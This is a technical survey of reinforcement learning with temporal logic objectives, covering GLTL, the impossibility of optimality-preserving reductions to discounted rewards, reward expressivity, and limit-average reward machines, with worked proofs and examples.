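GLTL formulas consist of propositions, "not", "and", and an until operator $\mathsf{U}_\mu$ with an expiry probability $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The operators $\mathsf{F}_\mu$ ("eventually") and $\mathsf{G}_\mu$ ("always") abbreviate until formulas in the same way as in LTL. Different operators in one formula may have different values of $\mu$. The 2017 paper has no "next" operator. (In its informal introduction, $\mu$ is the probability that an operator continues. Here it is always the probability of expiry, as in the paper's formal construction.)

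Each temporal operator applies to a window of $k$ steps, where $k$ is random and

$$\Pr(k = n) = \mu(1-\mu)^{n-1}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

The average window is $1/\mu$ steps long, so $\mu = 0.01$ gives 100 steps. At each step the current label may settle the operator's value. If it doesn't, the operator either expires, with probability $\mu$, and takes a default value, or continues to the next step. For propositions $a$ and $b$, the rules are as follows.

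| Operator | True at once if | False at once if | Value on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}_\mu\, b$ | $b$ holds now | never | false |
| $\mathsf{G}_\mu\, b$ | never | $b$ fails now | true |
| $a\,\mathsf{U}_\mu\, b$ | $b$ holds now | neither $a$ nor $b$ holds now | false |

The default values follow from the definitions. "Eventually" is false if its window closes without a success. "Always" is the negation of "eventually not", so it is true if its window closes without a violation.

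A single run therefore satisfies a formula with some probability, determined only by the expiries, instead of simply satisfying or violating it. If $b$ first holds at step $n$, counting from 0, then $\mathsf{F}_\mu\, b$ is true with probability $(1-\mu)^n$, because the operator must go $n$ steps without expiring. If $b$ first fails at step $n$, then $\mathsf{G}_\mu\, b$ is true with probability $1-(1-\mu)^n$. An agent gains by reaching a target sooner and by delaying a violation, neither of which matters in LTL.

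### From a formula to a learning problem

Littman and colleagues translate each formula into what they call a specification MDP. This is a small probabilistic machine that reads labels and ends in one of two final states, *accept* or *reject*. They build it up from the parts of the formula:

- The machine for a proposition $b$ reads one label and moves to *accept* if $b$ holds and to *reject* if it doesn't.
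- For "not", swap the two final states.
- For "and", run both machines in step. The combination rejects as soon as one of them rejects and accepts once both have accepted.
- For $\mathsf{F}_\mu\varphi$, run the machine for $\varphi$ and accept if it accepts. At any other step, reject with probability $\mu$. With probability $1-\mu$, carry on, restarting the machine for $\varphi$ if it has just rejected.
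- For $\psi\,\mathsf{U}_\mu\,\varphi$, do the same while also running the machine for $\psi$, which starts again each time it accepts. If it rejects before the machine for $\varphi$ has accepted, reject.

Finally, the machine runs synchronously with the environment, like the automaton in a product MDP. A run ends when the machine reaches a final state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if that state is *accept* and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total reward therefore equals its probability of satisfying the GLTL formula. As with the sink construction, the learner can simulate the added chance events with a biased coin, without knowing $P$.

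In the two-action example, the formula is $\neg\mathit{bad}\;\mathsf{U}_\mu\,\mathit{goal}$. Under $a_1$ the machine rejects in $b_1$, so the value is 0. Under $a_2$ it accepts with probability $(1-p)(1-\mu)^2$, since the formula must survive two chances to expire before the agent reaches the goal. The agent therefore prefers $a_2$ for every $p$ below 1 and every $\mu$ strictly between 0 and 1. (The paper names $a_1$ at this point, evidently a slip.)

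Littman and colleagues credit this success to the machine's memory of bad states, which lets the reward penalize only the first encounter. But the formula works because the machine also withholds the goal reward after any bad state. If the agent still received 1 at the goal after passing through $b_1$, the one-time penalty would have to exceed $p\gamma/(1-p)$, which again depends on $p$.

Expiry also limits how far ahead the learner must predict. A formula with one outermost temporal operator ends with probability at least $\mu$ at every step, so a run is still undecided after $H$ steps with probability at most $(1-\mu)^H$. For $\mu = 0.01$, this probability is below 0.01 after 459 steps, so later steps can change a policy's value by less than 0.01. The learner therefore needs to estimate the transition probabilities only accurately enough to predict 459 steps, which it can do from a finite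 number of samples.

The 2017 paper illustrates this with an example but doesn't prove a general bound on the number of samples. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove one in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They show that if, for any chosen error, a finite opening stretch of a run always determines the objective's value to within that error, then a number of samples that does not depend on $P$ is enough to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. They apply the theorem to three objectives, including GLTL.

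### Example tasks and results

Littman and colleagues write five standard reinforcement learning problems as formulas to show that temporal operators suit ordinary problems in the field. Driving a car up a hill is "eventually at the top", and balancing a pole on a cart is "always not dropped". Swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is "eventually always upright". In the taxi problem, the agent must pick up a passenger and then deliver them, written as $\mathsf{F}(\mathit{pickup} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{delivery})$. In the fifth problem, a small grid with a goal and a trap, the task is "not in the trap until at the goal".

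They then work through two grid worlds of 25 states with the formula

$$(\neg\mathit{blue}\;\mathsf{U}_\mu\;\mathit{red}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}_\mu(\mathit{red} \wedge \mathsf{F}_\mu\,\mathit{green}).$$

The agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell. Moves go astray with probability 0.02. In the first grid, the optimal path avoids dangerous cells where possible and visits red and then green. In the second, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent goes around the wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because blue cells are forbidden only until it reaches red. Combining either environment with the specification MDP gives 98 states, so the extra memory less than quadruples the number of states.

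These results show that the construction gives sensible behaviour in two small mazes. The paper reports only optimal paths and no learning runs, so the results are not evidence about learning. The mazes also don't test whether GLTL agrees with LTL in harder cases. The agent can finish the task in a few steps in both mazes, so a long window makes little difference.

### Where GLTL and LTL disagree

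Suppose a robot has to stay safe forever and can choose between two routes. One is an endless corridor with a 0.001 risk of a violation at every step. The other has a gate with a single 0.3 risk, after which the robot is permanently safe. Under the LTL formula $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$, the satisfaction probability is 0 for the corridor, because $0.999^n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and 0.7 for the gate.

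Under $\mathsf{G}_\mu\,\mathit{safe}$, the machine first checks the label for a violation and then lets the operator expire with probability $\mu$. If the robot starts in a safe state and each step carries a risk $\varepsilon$, the value $V$ of the corridor satisfies $V = \mu + (1-\mu)(1-\varepsilon)V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\mu}{\mu + (1-\mu)\varepsilon}.$$

At the gate, the operator may expire on the first, safe label. The value is therefore $\mu + 0.7(1-\mu)$, slightly more than 0.7.

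| Route | LTL | GLTL, $\mu = 0.01$ | GLTL, $\mu = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, risk 0.001 at every step | 0 | 0.910 | 0.500 |
| Gate, one risk of 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.703 | 0.700 |

With $\mu = 0.01$, GLTL ranks the corridor first and LTL ranks it last. The robot that maximises the GLTL value is certain to violate the safety requirement eventually, after 1,000 steps on average. The smaller $\mu$ restores the right order, but only for this particular risk. In general, GLTL prefers the gate only if

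$$\mu < \frac{7}{3}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

so for any fixed $\mu$, a small enough $\varepsilon$ reverses the order again.

Reachability has the same problem. For $\neg\mathit{stairs}\;\mathsf{U}_\mu\,\mathit{charger}$, expiry has the same effect as discounting by $1-\mu$. So with $\mu = 0.01$, the robot in the hall ranks its two routes as it did under the discounted reward with $\gamma = 0.99$, and again risks the stairs if the far door is open with probability only 0.01. A better expiry rule of this kind would not remove the problem, because Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that neither safety nor reachability has a robust reduction to discounted rewards.

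For nested operators, even an arbitrarily small $\mu$ may not help. The patrol objective "infinitely often at the charger" is an example, written $\mathsf{G}_\mu\mathsf{F}_\mu\,\mathit{charger}$ with the same $\mu$ for both operators. At each step away from the charger, the inner operator may expire, which makes the whole formula false, or the outer one may expire, which makes it true. A robot that never recharges therefore scores about 0.5. If a robot recharges every ten steps, the inner operator can expire on nine of those steps and the outer one on all ten, so the robot scores about 10/19, or 0.53. In LTL their satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 1. A gamble that lets the robot stay at a charger forever with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it without one, scores about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ and beats the reliable patrol. Making $\mu$ smaller doesn't reverse this order, so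 there is no correct threshold for $\mu$ here, whereas the sink construction of Hahn and colleagues has one for each MDP.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, accordingly place GLTL among the logics that do not converge to LTL in a limit, or are not known to. Another difficulty is that the semantics of nested operators in GLTL are unclear, according to Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, who study a logic that discounts the value of a formula directly. The restart rule is one reason for doubt. In $\mathsf{F}_\mu(\mathit{red} \wedge \mathsf{F}_\mu\,\mathit{green})$, suppose the agent visits red at steps 3 and 5 and the inner operator, started at step 3, expires at step 6. The machine then waits for another visit to red. It never started the inner operator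 at step 5, although LTL allows any visit to red to count.

Conjunctions can also produce odd behaviour, because the policy in the combined MDP can depend on whether an operator has expired. Under $\mathsf{G}_\mu\neg\mathit{stairs} \wedge \mathsf{F}_\mu\,\mathit{charger}$, the robot avoids the stairs while the first operator is active. Once a random draw in the learner's software ends that operator, the robot has no further reason to avoid the stairs on its way to the charger, even though nothing in the building has changed.

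GLTL is therefore environment-independent only in the meaning of its formulas. Once the user has fixed the expiry probabilities, the same machine gives the right reward for a formula in every MDP with the same propositions. But whether the best GLTL policy is also the best LTL policy depends on the transition probabilities, as do the thresholds for $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ in the automaton-based schemes. GLTL has an optimality-preserving translation into rewards because its objective differs from LTL's.

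Littman and colleagues accept the difference because they consider LTL impossible to learn. Suppose an agent must stay in a good state forever and has two actions there. One never makes it leave, and the other makes it leave for good with a small probability $\varepsilon > 0$. Only the safe action is near-optimal, so the agent must learn which one it is, but no number of trials fixed in advance can distinguish a probability of exactly 0 from a sufficiently small one. Littman and colleagues therefore call LTL formulas "simply too unforgiving to be used with any confidence in a learning setting". Under GLTL, an error of 0.001 in the estimated probability of leaving changes the value of an action by at most $0.001/\mu$, or 0.01 for $\mu = 0.1$, whereas under LTL the same error can change it from 1 to 0.

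This is a good reason to give up exact agreement with LTL, but it doesn't help the user choose $\mu$. For a single "always" or "eventually", a natural way to interpret $\mu$ is as the chance that the task ends at each step. If a robot will be in service for about 100 steps, the corridor's score of 0.91 is close to the robot's chance of finishing its service there without a violation, and the corridor really is the better route. A user who wants the robot to stay safe indefinitely has no number of steps to base $\mu$ on, and every choice of $\mu$ ranks some pair of routes in the wrong order for that user.

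## Why no discounted reward works for every environment, 2021

The sink construction, the two discount factors and GLTL all require the user to choose a number, and the right choice depends on transition probabilities that the user doesn't know. In 2021, Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward on the unmodified MDP can avoid this problem. Their theorem concerns "eventually $b$", one of the simplest temporal objectives. They showed that the states, actions, initial state and labels can be fixed so that, for every reward machine and every discount factor, some transition probability function $P$ makes a policy optimal for the discounted reward but not for reaching $b$. So there is no optimality-preserving translation from reachability to discounted rewards, nor from LTL, which includes reachability.

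### Gambling or waiting

The proof uses an MDP with four states: a start, a goal, a waiting state and a dead end. Only the goal carries the label $b$. The agent makes a single choice, in the start state. If it gambles, it reaches the goal at once with probability $p$ and otherwise enters the dead end. If it waits, it moves to the waiting state, and from there it reaches the goal with probability $q$ at each step. It can never leave the goal or the dead end. (The published MDP has one more parameter, the probability that the second action really leads to the waiting state, but the proof always sets it to 1.)

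For every $q > 0$, an agent that waits reaches the goal with probability 1, so waiting is better than gambling whenever $p$ is below 1. Now let $p = 0.5$, and let the reward be 1 on first reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Gambling is worth 0.5. Waiting takes one step to get to the waiting state and then an uncertain number of further steps, so it is worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} q(1-q)^{k-1} = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

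With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.01$ this is 0.083, and the reward-maximising agent gambles. Waiting is worth more than 0.5 only if

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+q},$$

and this threshold tends to 1 as $q$ shrinks.

| $q$ | Threshold for $\gamma$ | Value of waiting, $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9091 | 0.474 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.9901 | 0.083 | 0.497 | 0.909 |
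| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.4997 |

This is the same problem the robot had with the far door, and so far it rules out only one reward. A designer might try to fix it by rewarding the agent for waiting. Suppose each step that ends in the goal earns 1, each step that ends in the waiting state earns 0.9, and $\gamma$ is still 0.9. Reaching the goal at once is then worth 10 and the gamble is worth 5, while waiting with $q = 0.01$ is worth about 9.08, so the agent correctly waits instead of gambling.

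But the same reward must also be correct when $q = 0$. Waiting then cannot succeed but is still worth 9, so the agent waits forever and gives up a 0.5 chance of success. A faithful reward must value endless waiting below the gamble, and discounting then gives a very long wait almost the same value as an endless one.

### The proof

Suppose for contradiction that some reward machine and discount factor $\gamma$ preserve optimality for all values of $p$ and $q$. A reward machine has finitely many reward values, so we can shift and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which policies are optimal. Every run then has a discounted return of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

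The first step uses the deterministic case, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, where the gamble always reaches the goal and waiting never does. Let $G$ be the discounted reward of going straight to the goal and staying there, and let $W$ be the discounted reward of waiting forever. The gamble must have a strictly higher reward than waiting, so there is a gap $\varepsilon > 0$ with $G \ge W + \varepsilon$.

The second step finds a horizon beyond which rewards hardly matter. Choose $t$ so large that $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma) \le \varepsilon/2$, and let $W_t$ be the discounted reward that an agent has collected after $t$ steps in the waiting state. Since $W_t \le W$,

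$$G \;\ge\; W_t + \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The last step chooses probabilities that hide the merit of waiting beyond this horizon. Take $q > 0$ so small that the agent leaves the waiting state within $t$ steps with probability at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/8$. The runs in which this happens add at most $\varepsilon/8$ to the value of waiting. In all other runs the agent collects $W_t$ and then at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Finally, take $p < 1$ so close to 1 that $pG$ is still at least $W_t + \gamma^t/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon/4$. Writing $J$ for the expected discounted reward,

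$$J(\text{gamble}) \;\ge\; W_t + \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \;>\; W_t + \frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon}{8} \;\ge\; J(\text{wait}).$$

The gamble maximises the reward, but it reaches the goal with probability $p < 1$, whereas waiting reaches it with probability 1. This contradicts the assumption.

If the reward is 1 on first reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is $\varepsilon = 1$ and the horizon is $t = 29$. The recipe then allows $q = 0.0004$ and $p = 0.75$, which makes gambling worth 0.75 and waiting worth about 0.004. These constants are conservative, since the table shows that gambling is worth more than waiting even at much larger values of $q$.

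The proof allows $p$ to be very close to 1, but fixing $p = 0.5$ shows that the agent can lose a lot. Compare $q = 0$ with a tiny positive $q$. If the reward makes waiting at least as good as the gamble at $q = 0$, some reward-maximising agent waits forever and succeeds with probability 0 instead of 0.5. If the reward makes the gamble strictly better at $q = 0$, the gamble stays better for some $q > 0$, because discounted values change continuously with $q$. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 1. So for every discounted reward there is some $P$ where the agent loses at least 0.5 in satisfaction probability, and the translation fails even if we ask only for nearly optimal behaviour.

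### Memory does not help, and neither does a safety objective

The proof does not rely on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it also covers any reward that depends on the whole run so far, as long as its values lie between 0 and 1, as Alur and colleagues note. Unlimited memory does not help because it records only what has already happened, and during the first $t$ steps of waiting the run usually looks the same whether $q$ is zero or tiny. By the time a difference appears, the discount has shrunk all remaining rewards to almost nothing.

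The result requires bounded rewards. A reward with unlimited memory could count the steps and give a reward of $\gamma^{-i}$ for first reaching the goal at step $i$. This would cancel the discount, so the discounted sum would equal the probability of reaching the goal for every $P$. A finite reward machine cannot do this because it has a largest reward. Discount factors that vary with the state don't help either. A finite MDP has a largest discount factor, which is still below 1, and the proof still works with it in place of $\gamma$.

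For safety, Alur and colleagues say only that the proof is easy to modify. The corridor and the gate from the discussion of GLTL show how. Let $q$ be the corridor's risk at each step. At $q = 0$ the corridor is safe, so a faithful reward must make it strictly better than the gate. By continuity, the reward still favors the corridor for some $q > 0$. But for every positive $q$, a violation in the corridor is certain to come eventually, so the gate is the better route. The discount hides this violation, just as it hides a success that is certain to come in the reachability case.

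### What the theorem does not exclude

By the theorem, each discounted reward fails for some $P$, but each $P$ may still have a discounted reward that works. For "eventually $b$", every $P$ has one. With a reward of 1 on first reaching $b$, a policy's discounted value never exceeds its probability of reaching $b$, and it approaches that probability as $\gamma$ tends to 1. A value of $\gamma$ close enough to 1 therefore rules out every suboptimal policy, as with $\zeta$ in the sink construction. In the waiting example, any $\gamma$ above $1/(1+q)$ works.

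Partial knowledge can also be enough. A user who knows that $p = 0.5$ and that $q$ is at least 0.01 can safely set $\gamma = 0.991$. The theorem is therefore consistent with the guarantees that researchers continue to prove for discounted rewards with suitably chosen parameters, such as the one for product MDPs in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026).

The published proof doesn't cover a translation that knows the support of $P$ but not the probabilities, because the proof compares $q = 0$ with $q > 0$, and these have different supports. In the four-state MDP, knowing the support is enough to choose a suitable reward. If $q > 0$ and $p < 1$, waiting is always right, so the designer can reward it.

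A small change to the MDP closes this gap. At each step in the waiting state, the agent now reaches the goal with probability $u$ and the dead end with probability $v$, both positive, so waiting succeeds with probability $u/(u+v)$. If this is 0.2, a faithful reward must value waiting above a gamble with $p = 0.1$ and below one with $p = 0.3$. If it is 0.8, the reward must value waiting above a gamble with $p = 0.7$ and below one with $p = 0.9$. The value of a gamble is $pG + (1-p)D$, where $D$ is the value of going straight to the dead end, so the two values of waiting must differ by at least $0.4(G-D)$, a fixed positive amount. But when $u$ and $v$ shrink with their ratio unchanged, both values approach $W$, the value of waiting forever. No discounted reward can therefore satisfy these constraints for all positive $u$ and $v$, even though the support is the same throughout.

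The theorem also assumes that the reduction leaves the MDP unchanged. Alur and colleagues list as an open problem whether a reduction that enlarges the MDP, as the sink construction does, can preserve optimality without any knowledge of $P$, using discounted or limit-average rewards. For discounted rewards, they rule out only robust reductions of this kind.

Two 2026 papers nevertheless describe the result too broadly. Palasamudram and colleagues correctly report that no optimality-preserving translation exists, but describe this as "ruling out any reduction between the two problem classes". Chang and Bansal likewise write that no optimality-preserving reduction from reachability to discounted-sum rewards exists, which Theorem 1 alone doesn't prove.

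A short continuity argument nonetheless proves the broader claim for a large class of reductions. Suppose a reduction produces a discounted reward and a finite enlarged MDP, with any reward machine folded into its states, and each step there uses at most one step of the original. Keep $p = 0.5$ and let $q$ shrink to 0. The enlarged MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so one of them is optimal for infinitely many values of $q$ that tend to 0. Discounted values vary continuously with the transition probabilities, so this policy is also optimal at $q = 0$. The reduction turns it into one fixed policy for the original MDP, but that policy would have to gamble at $q = 0$ and wait at $q > 0$, which is impossible.

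The argument works only if the enlarged MDP's probabilities vary continuously with the original ones. It fails if a single step can stand for "wait until something happens", since at $q = 0$ such a step never ends. It also fails for limit averages, which can jump when a transition probability reaches 0. It does not apply to learners that solve a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1, because they do not optimize a single fixed reward.

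### A separate question: which tasks can a reward express?

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) published another impossibility result that is easy to confuse with this one. They consider a designer who knows the whole environment, including its transition probabilities and discount factor, and ask which tasks she can convey through a Markov reward, the ordinary kind without memory.

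The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of runs of a given length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the same value from the start state and every other deterministic memoryless policy has a lower value. The main theorem is that for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward expresses.

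One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If both of these are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which take the same action in both states, are also optimal. This holds for any discount factor and any transition probabilities.

This failure comes from requiring several policies, and no others, to tie for first place. An optimality-preserving translation doesn't require that. Under the criterion of Alur and colleagues, the same task is easy because the designer can reward the first action in one state and the second action in the other. This leaves only one optimal policy, and it is acceptable. Memory could also avoid this failure, because the reward in one state could then favor a different action from the one the agent took in the other, whereas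 no amount of memory overcomes Theorem 1.

Abel and colleagues also give linear-programming algorithms that find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. They ran one of these algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, with 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, so the counterexamples are not isolated cases. They do not characterise the inexpressible tasks in general. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) later derived necessary and sufficient conditions for expressibility for three ways of specifying an ordering of policies.

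Another of their theorems is closer to the question of unknown probabilities. It shows that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by one reward in all of them. They conclude that a designer who is unsure of the environment may be unable to write a suitable reward. However, the theorem concerns a finite list of environments with given discount factors. For "eventually $b$", a designer who can choose $\gamma$ can handle any finite list by taking $\gamma$ above the largest threshold. Theorem 1 depends on having infinitely many candidates for $P$, with values of $q$ arbitrarily close to 0.

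## Long-run average rewards, 2021–2022: what label-only rewards can express

Discounted rewards fail because an event that comes late enough in a run hardly changes the sum. The limit average avoids this problem because it depends only on the long run. In the earlier choice between gambling and waiting, a reward of 1 per step from the moment the agent reaches the goal gives gambling a limit average of $p$. It gives waiting a limit average of 1 for every $q > 0$, however long the average wait, and 0 for $q = 0$. The satisfaction probability has the same jump at $q = 0$, which discounted values cannot reproduce.

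In their 2021 paper, Alur and colleagues also found that limit-average rewards from an abstract reward machine, which reads only labels, can express reachability and safety, but not "infinitely often $b$".

### Reachability and safety

For "eventually $b$", a machine with two states is enough:

| Machine state | Label of the next MDP state | New machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| searching | no $b$ | searching | 0 |
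| searching | $b$ | found | 1 |
| found | anything | found | 1 |

Under a given policy, let $P_i$ be the probability that $b$ has occurred in one of the steps $1, \ldots, i$. The machine pays 1 on a transition exactly when $b$ has occurred by the end of it, so the expected average reward after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_t}{t}.$$

The numbers $P_i$ never decrease, and they converge to the probability of ever reaching $b$. Their running average has the same limit, so the policy's limit-average reward equals its satisfaction probability. (The machine never reads the label of the initial state. If $b$ holds there, every policy satisfies the objective, so the learner cannot choose wrongly.)

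The machine needs its second state because the agent may be able to leave the goal. If the reward were 1 for each $b$ and 0 otherwise, an agent that reached the goal once and then left would have a limit average of 0.

For safety, $b$ marks the unsafe states and each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The machine now gives reward 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on, so its expected limit average is 1 minus the probability of ever reaching $b$. The corridor therefore has value 0 whenever its risk per step is positive, and the gate has value 0.7, which match the probabilities of satisfying the LTL safety objective.

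Both machines work for every MDP with the proposition $b$, without any information about $P$. They are also robust, because a policy whose reward is within 0.01 of the highest has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the highest.

The construction extends to every Boolean combination of reachability and safety objectives. The machine records which propositions have occurred and gives a reward of 1 at each step where the record satisfies the combination, and 0 otherwise. The record can only grow, so it changes finitely often and the reward eventually stays at 0 or 1. For the robot that must reach the charger and never touch the stairs, the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step where the record contains the charger but not the stairs.

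### Why "infinitely often b" is different

No finite history determines whether "infinitely often $b$" holds. The obvious machine, which gives a reward of 1 for each $b$, has the same flaw as the reward for a Rabin pair: it gives a higher average reward to frequent visits than to certain ones. A route that is certain to reach $b$ every 100 steps averages 0.01 per step. A route with a 0.5 chance of $b$ at every step forever, and a 0.5 chance of no $b$ at all, has an expected average of 0.5, so the learner chooses it even though it is less likely to satisfy the objective.

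A machine with more memory can correct this example by counting the steps since the last $b$ and giving a reward of 1 as long as the count is below 1,000. The certain route then has an average reward of 1. But a route with a $b$ every 10,000 steps has an average reward of only 0.1, so the learner again chooses the gamble.

Theorem 3 of Alur and colleagues generalises this failure. For every abstract reward machine with limit-average rewards, there is an MDP in which some reward-maximising policy is not optimal for "infinitely often $b$". Suppose, for contradiction, that some machine is faithful in every MDP, with its rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A loop is a sequence of labels that takes the machine from a state back to itself, and $A(C)$ is the average reward along a loop $C$.

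1. **Compare all-$b$ loops with no-$b$ loops.** Let $C_+$ be a loop in which every label contains $b$, and $C_-$ one in which no label does. Build an MDP whose only choice is at the start. One action produces labels that steer the machine to $C_+$ and then repeat it forever, and the other does the same for $C_-$. The satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0, so a faithful machine must have $A(C_+) > A(C_-)$.
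2. **Find a uniform gap.** The machine has finitely many states, so it has finitely many loops that visit no state twice before closing. There is therefore a single $\varepsilon > 0$ with $A(C_+) \ge A(C_-) + \varepsilon$ for all such pairs.
3. **Make $b$ rare.** Steer the machine into a set of states that it can never leave and in which every state can reach every other. Feed it labels without $b$ until a state $u$ repeats, which gives a no-$b$ loop $C_-$ of some length $k$. From $u$, feed it one $b$ and then whatever labels bring it back to $u$, which gives a loop $C$ of some length $k'$. Now let $C_m$ be the loop that goes round $C_-$ $m$ times and then round $C$ once. Repeating $C_m$ forever satisfies the objective, but its average reward is at most
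$$A(C_-) + \frac{k'}{mk+k'}.$$
As $m$ grows, the $b$ recurs ever more rarely and the excess over $A(C_-)$ shrinks to zero. Choose $m$ so that the excess is at most $\varepsilon/2$.
4. **Offer a gamble.** Build an MDP with two actions at the start. One leads with probability $p < 1$ to an endless $C_+$ and otherwise to a dead end without $b$. The other leads with certainty to an endless $C_m$. For $p$ close enough to 1, the gamble earns at least $pA(C_+) \ge A(C_m) + \varepsilon/4$. The learner gambles and satisfies the objective with probability $p$, although the other action satisfies it with probability 1.

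In this proof $p$ is close to 1, so the learner may lose little. A small change to the last step makes the loss almost total. If the losing branch of the gamble steers the machine to $u$ and then never produces $b$ again, that branch earns $A(C_-)$. The gamble is then worth at least $A(C_-) + p\varepsilon$, and for any $p > 0$, $A(C_m)$ is below that when $m is large enough. Taking $p = 0.01$ gives an MDP in which the learner gives up certain success for a 1% chance of it.

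### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem for discounted rewards shows that, for one fixed set of states and actions, every bounded reward fails, even one with unlimited memory. Theorem 3 is weaker in both respects. Its MDP depends on the machine and needs more states the longer the machine can wait for a $b$. The theorem also applies only to finite machines.

With unlimited memory, a label-only reward can be faithful to "infinitely often $b$" in every finite MDP. Let the reward at step $i$ be 1 if $b$ has occurred within the last $\sqrt{i}$ steps, and 0 otherwise. A run with finitely many $b$'s has an average of 0, so no policy earns more than its satisfaction probability. Some memoryless policy is optimal for the objective, and its long gaps between $b$'s are exponentially unlikely. Gaps longer than $\sqrt{i}$ therefore become negligible, and this policy earns exactly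 its satisfaction probability. However, the reward is of little use to a learner. Its step count grows forever, so the MDP combined with the reward's memory is infinite and the standard algorithms do not apply.

Alur and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out a translation that builds a different abstract machine for each set of states, actions and labels. However, an MDP with five states shows that tailoring the machine in this way is not enough if it still reads only labels. At the start, a robot can either gamble or patrol. If it gambles, it reaches a charger and stays there forever with probability $p$, and otherwise enters a dead end. If it patrols, it waits in a corridor, from which it gets to a second charger with probability $q$ at each step. After each charge, it returns to the corridor with probability $1-r$ and enters the dead end with probability $r$. Neither the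 corridor nor the dead end has a label. For $q > 0$, the patrol satisfies "infinitely often at a charger" with probability 1 if $r = 0$ and with probability 0 if $r > 0$.

Let $G$ be the machine's average reward when every label is *charger*, and $D$ its average when none is. The case $p = 1$, $q = 0$ requires $G > D$. For $r = 0$ and $q > 0$, the patrol must have a higher average reward than the gamble for every $p < 1$, so its average must be at least $G$. For $r > 0$ and $q > 0$, it must have a lower average than the gamble for every $p > 0$, so its average can be at most $D$. When $q$ is tiny, the machine reads almost only long stretches without a label. With $r = 0$, the patrol's average reward is then roughly the mean of the machine's rewards over all these stretches. With a tiny $r$, it is the machine's average reward on one endless stretch that follows a random and usually large number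 of charges, and in expectation this approaches the same mean. The two averages are therefore close, but the requirements put them at least $G - D$ apart, so the machine cannot satisfy both.

A machine that reads states can give a reward of 1 at either charger, 1 in the corridor after the first charge, and 0 everywhere else. The limit average of these rewards equals the satisfaction probability for all $p$, $q$ and $r$.

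In Open Problem 1, Alur and colleagues ask whether such a machine always exists for the given states and actions, that is, whether there is an optimality-preserving translation from LTL to reward machines with limit-average rewards. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answered yes.

### Absolute liveness in communicating MDPs

Another way around Theorem 3 is to restrict the objectives and the MDPs. In 2022, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues did this in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that learn in a single lifetime without being reset to the initial state.

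Their translation covers absolute liveness objectives. Some label sequence must satisfy such an objective, and adding any finite sequence of labels to the front of a satisfying sequence must give another satisfying sequence. An LTL formula $\varphi$ expresses an absolute liveness objective if it is satisfiable and equivalent to $\mathsf{F}\varphi$. "Eventually $a$", "infinitely often $a$" and "eventually always $a$" qualify. "Always $a$" does not, because adding a label without $a$ to the front violates it. In the extended version of the paper, Kazemi and colleagues give $a \vee \mathsf{F}b$ as another objective that does not qualify. A sequence may satisfy it only because $a$ holds at the start, and adding a different label to the front can then violate it. A user can turn any satisfiable $\varphi$ into an absolute liveness objective by asking for $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ instead, but this changes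 the task. For example, a robot with the objective $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$ may fall down the stairs any finite number of times before it starts to avoid them.

The MDP must be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The extended version proves that in such an MDP, the highest satisfaction probability of an absolute liveness objective is either 0 or 1. If the agent can satisfy the objective with positive probability, there is an accepting end component, and the agent can keep trying until it reaches it.

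This is why the translation is compatible with Theorem 3, even though "infinitely often $b$" is an absolute liveness objective. The proof of Theorem 3 relies on a gamble that the agent can lose permanently, and a communicating MDP has no dead ends. An agent that loses the gamble can return to the start and try again until it wins. For "infinitely often $b$", a reward of 1 for each $b$ is therefore already faithful. If the agent can reach $b$, any policy with the highest average reward visits it infinitely often with probability 1.

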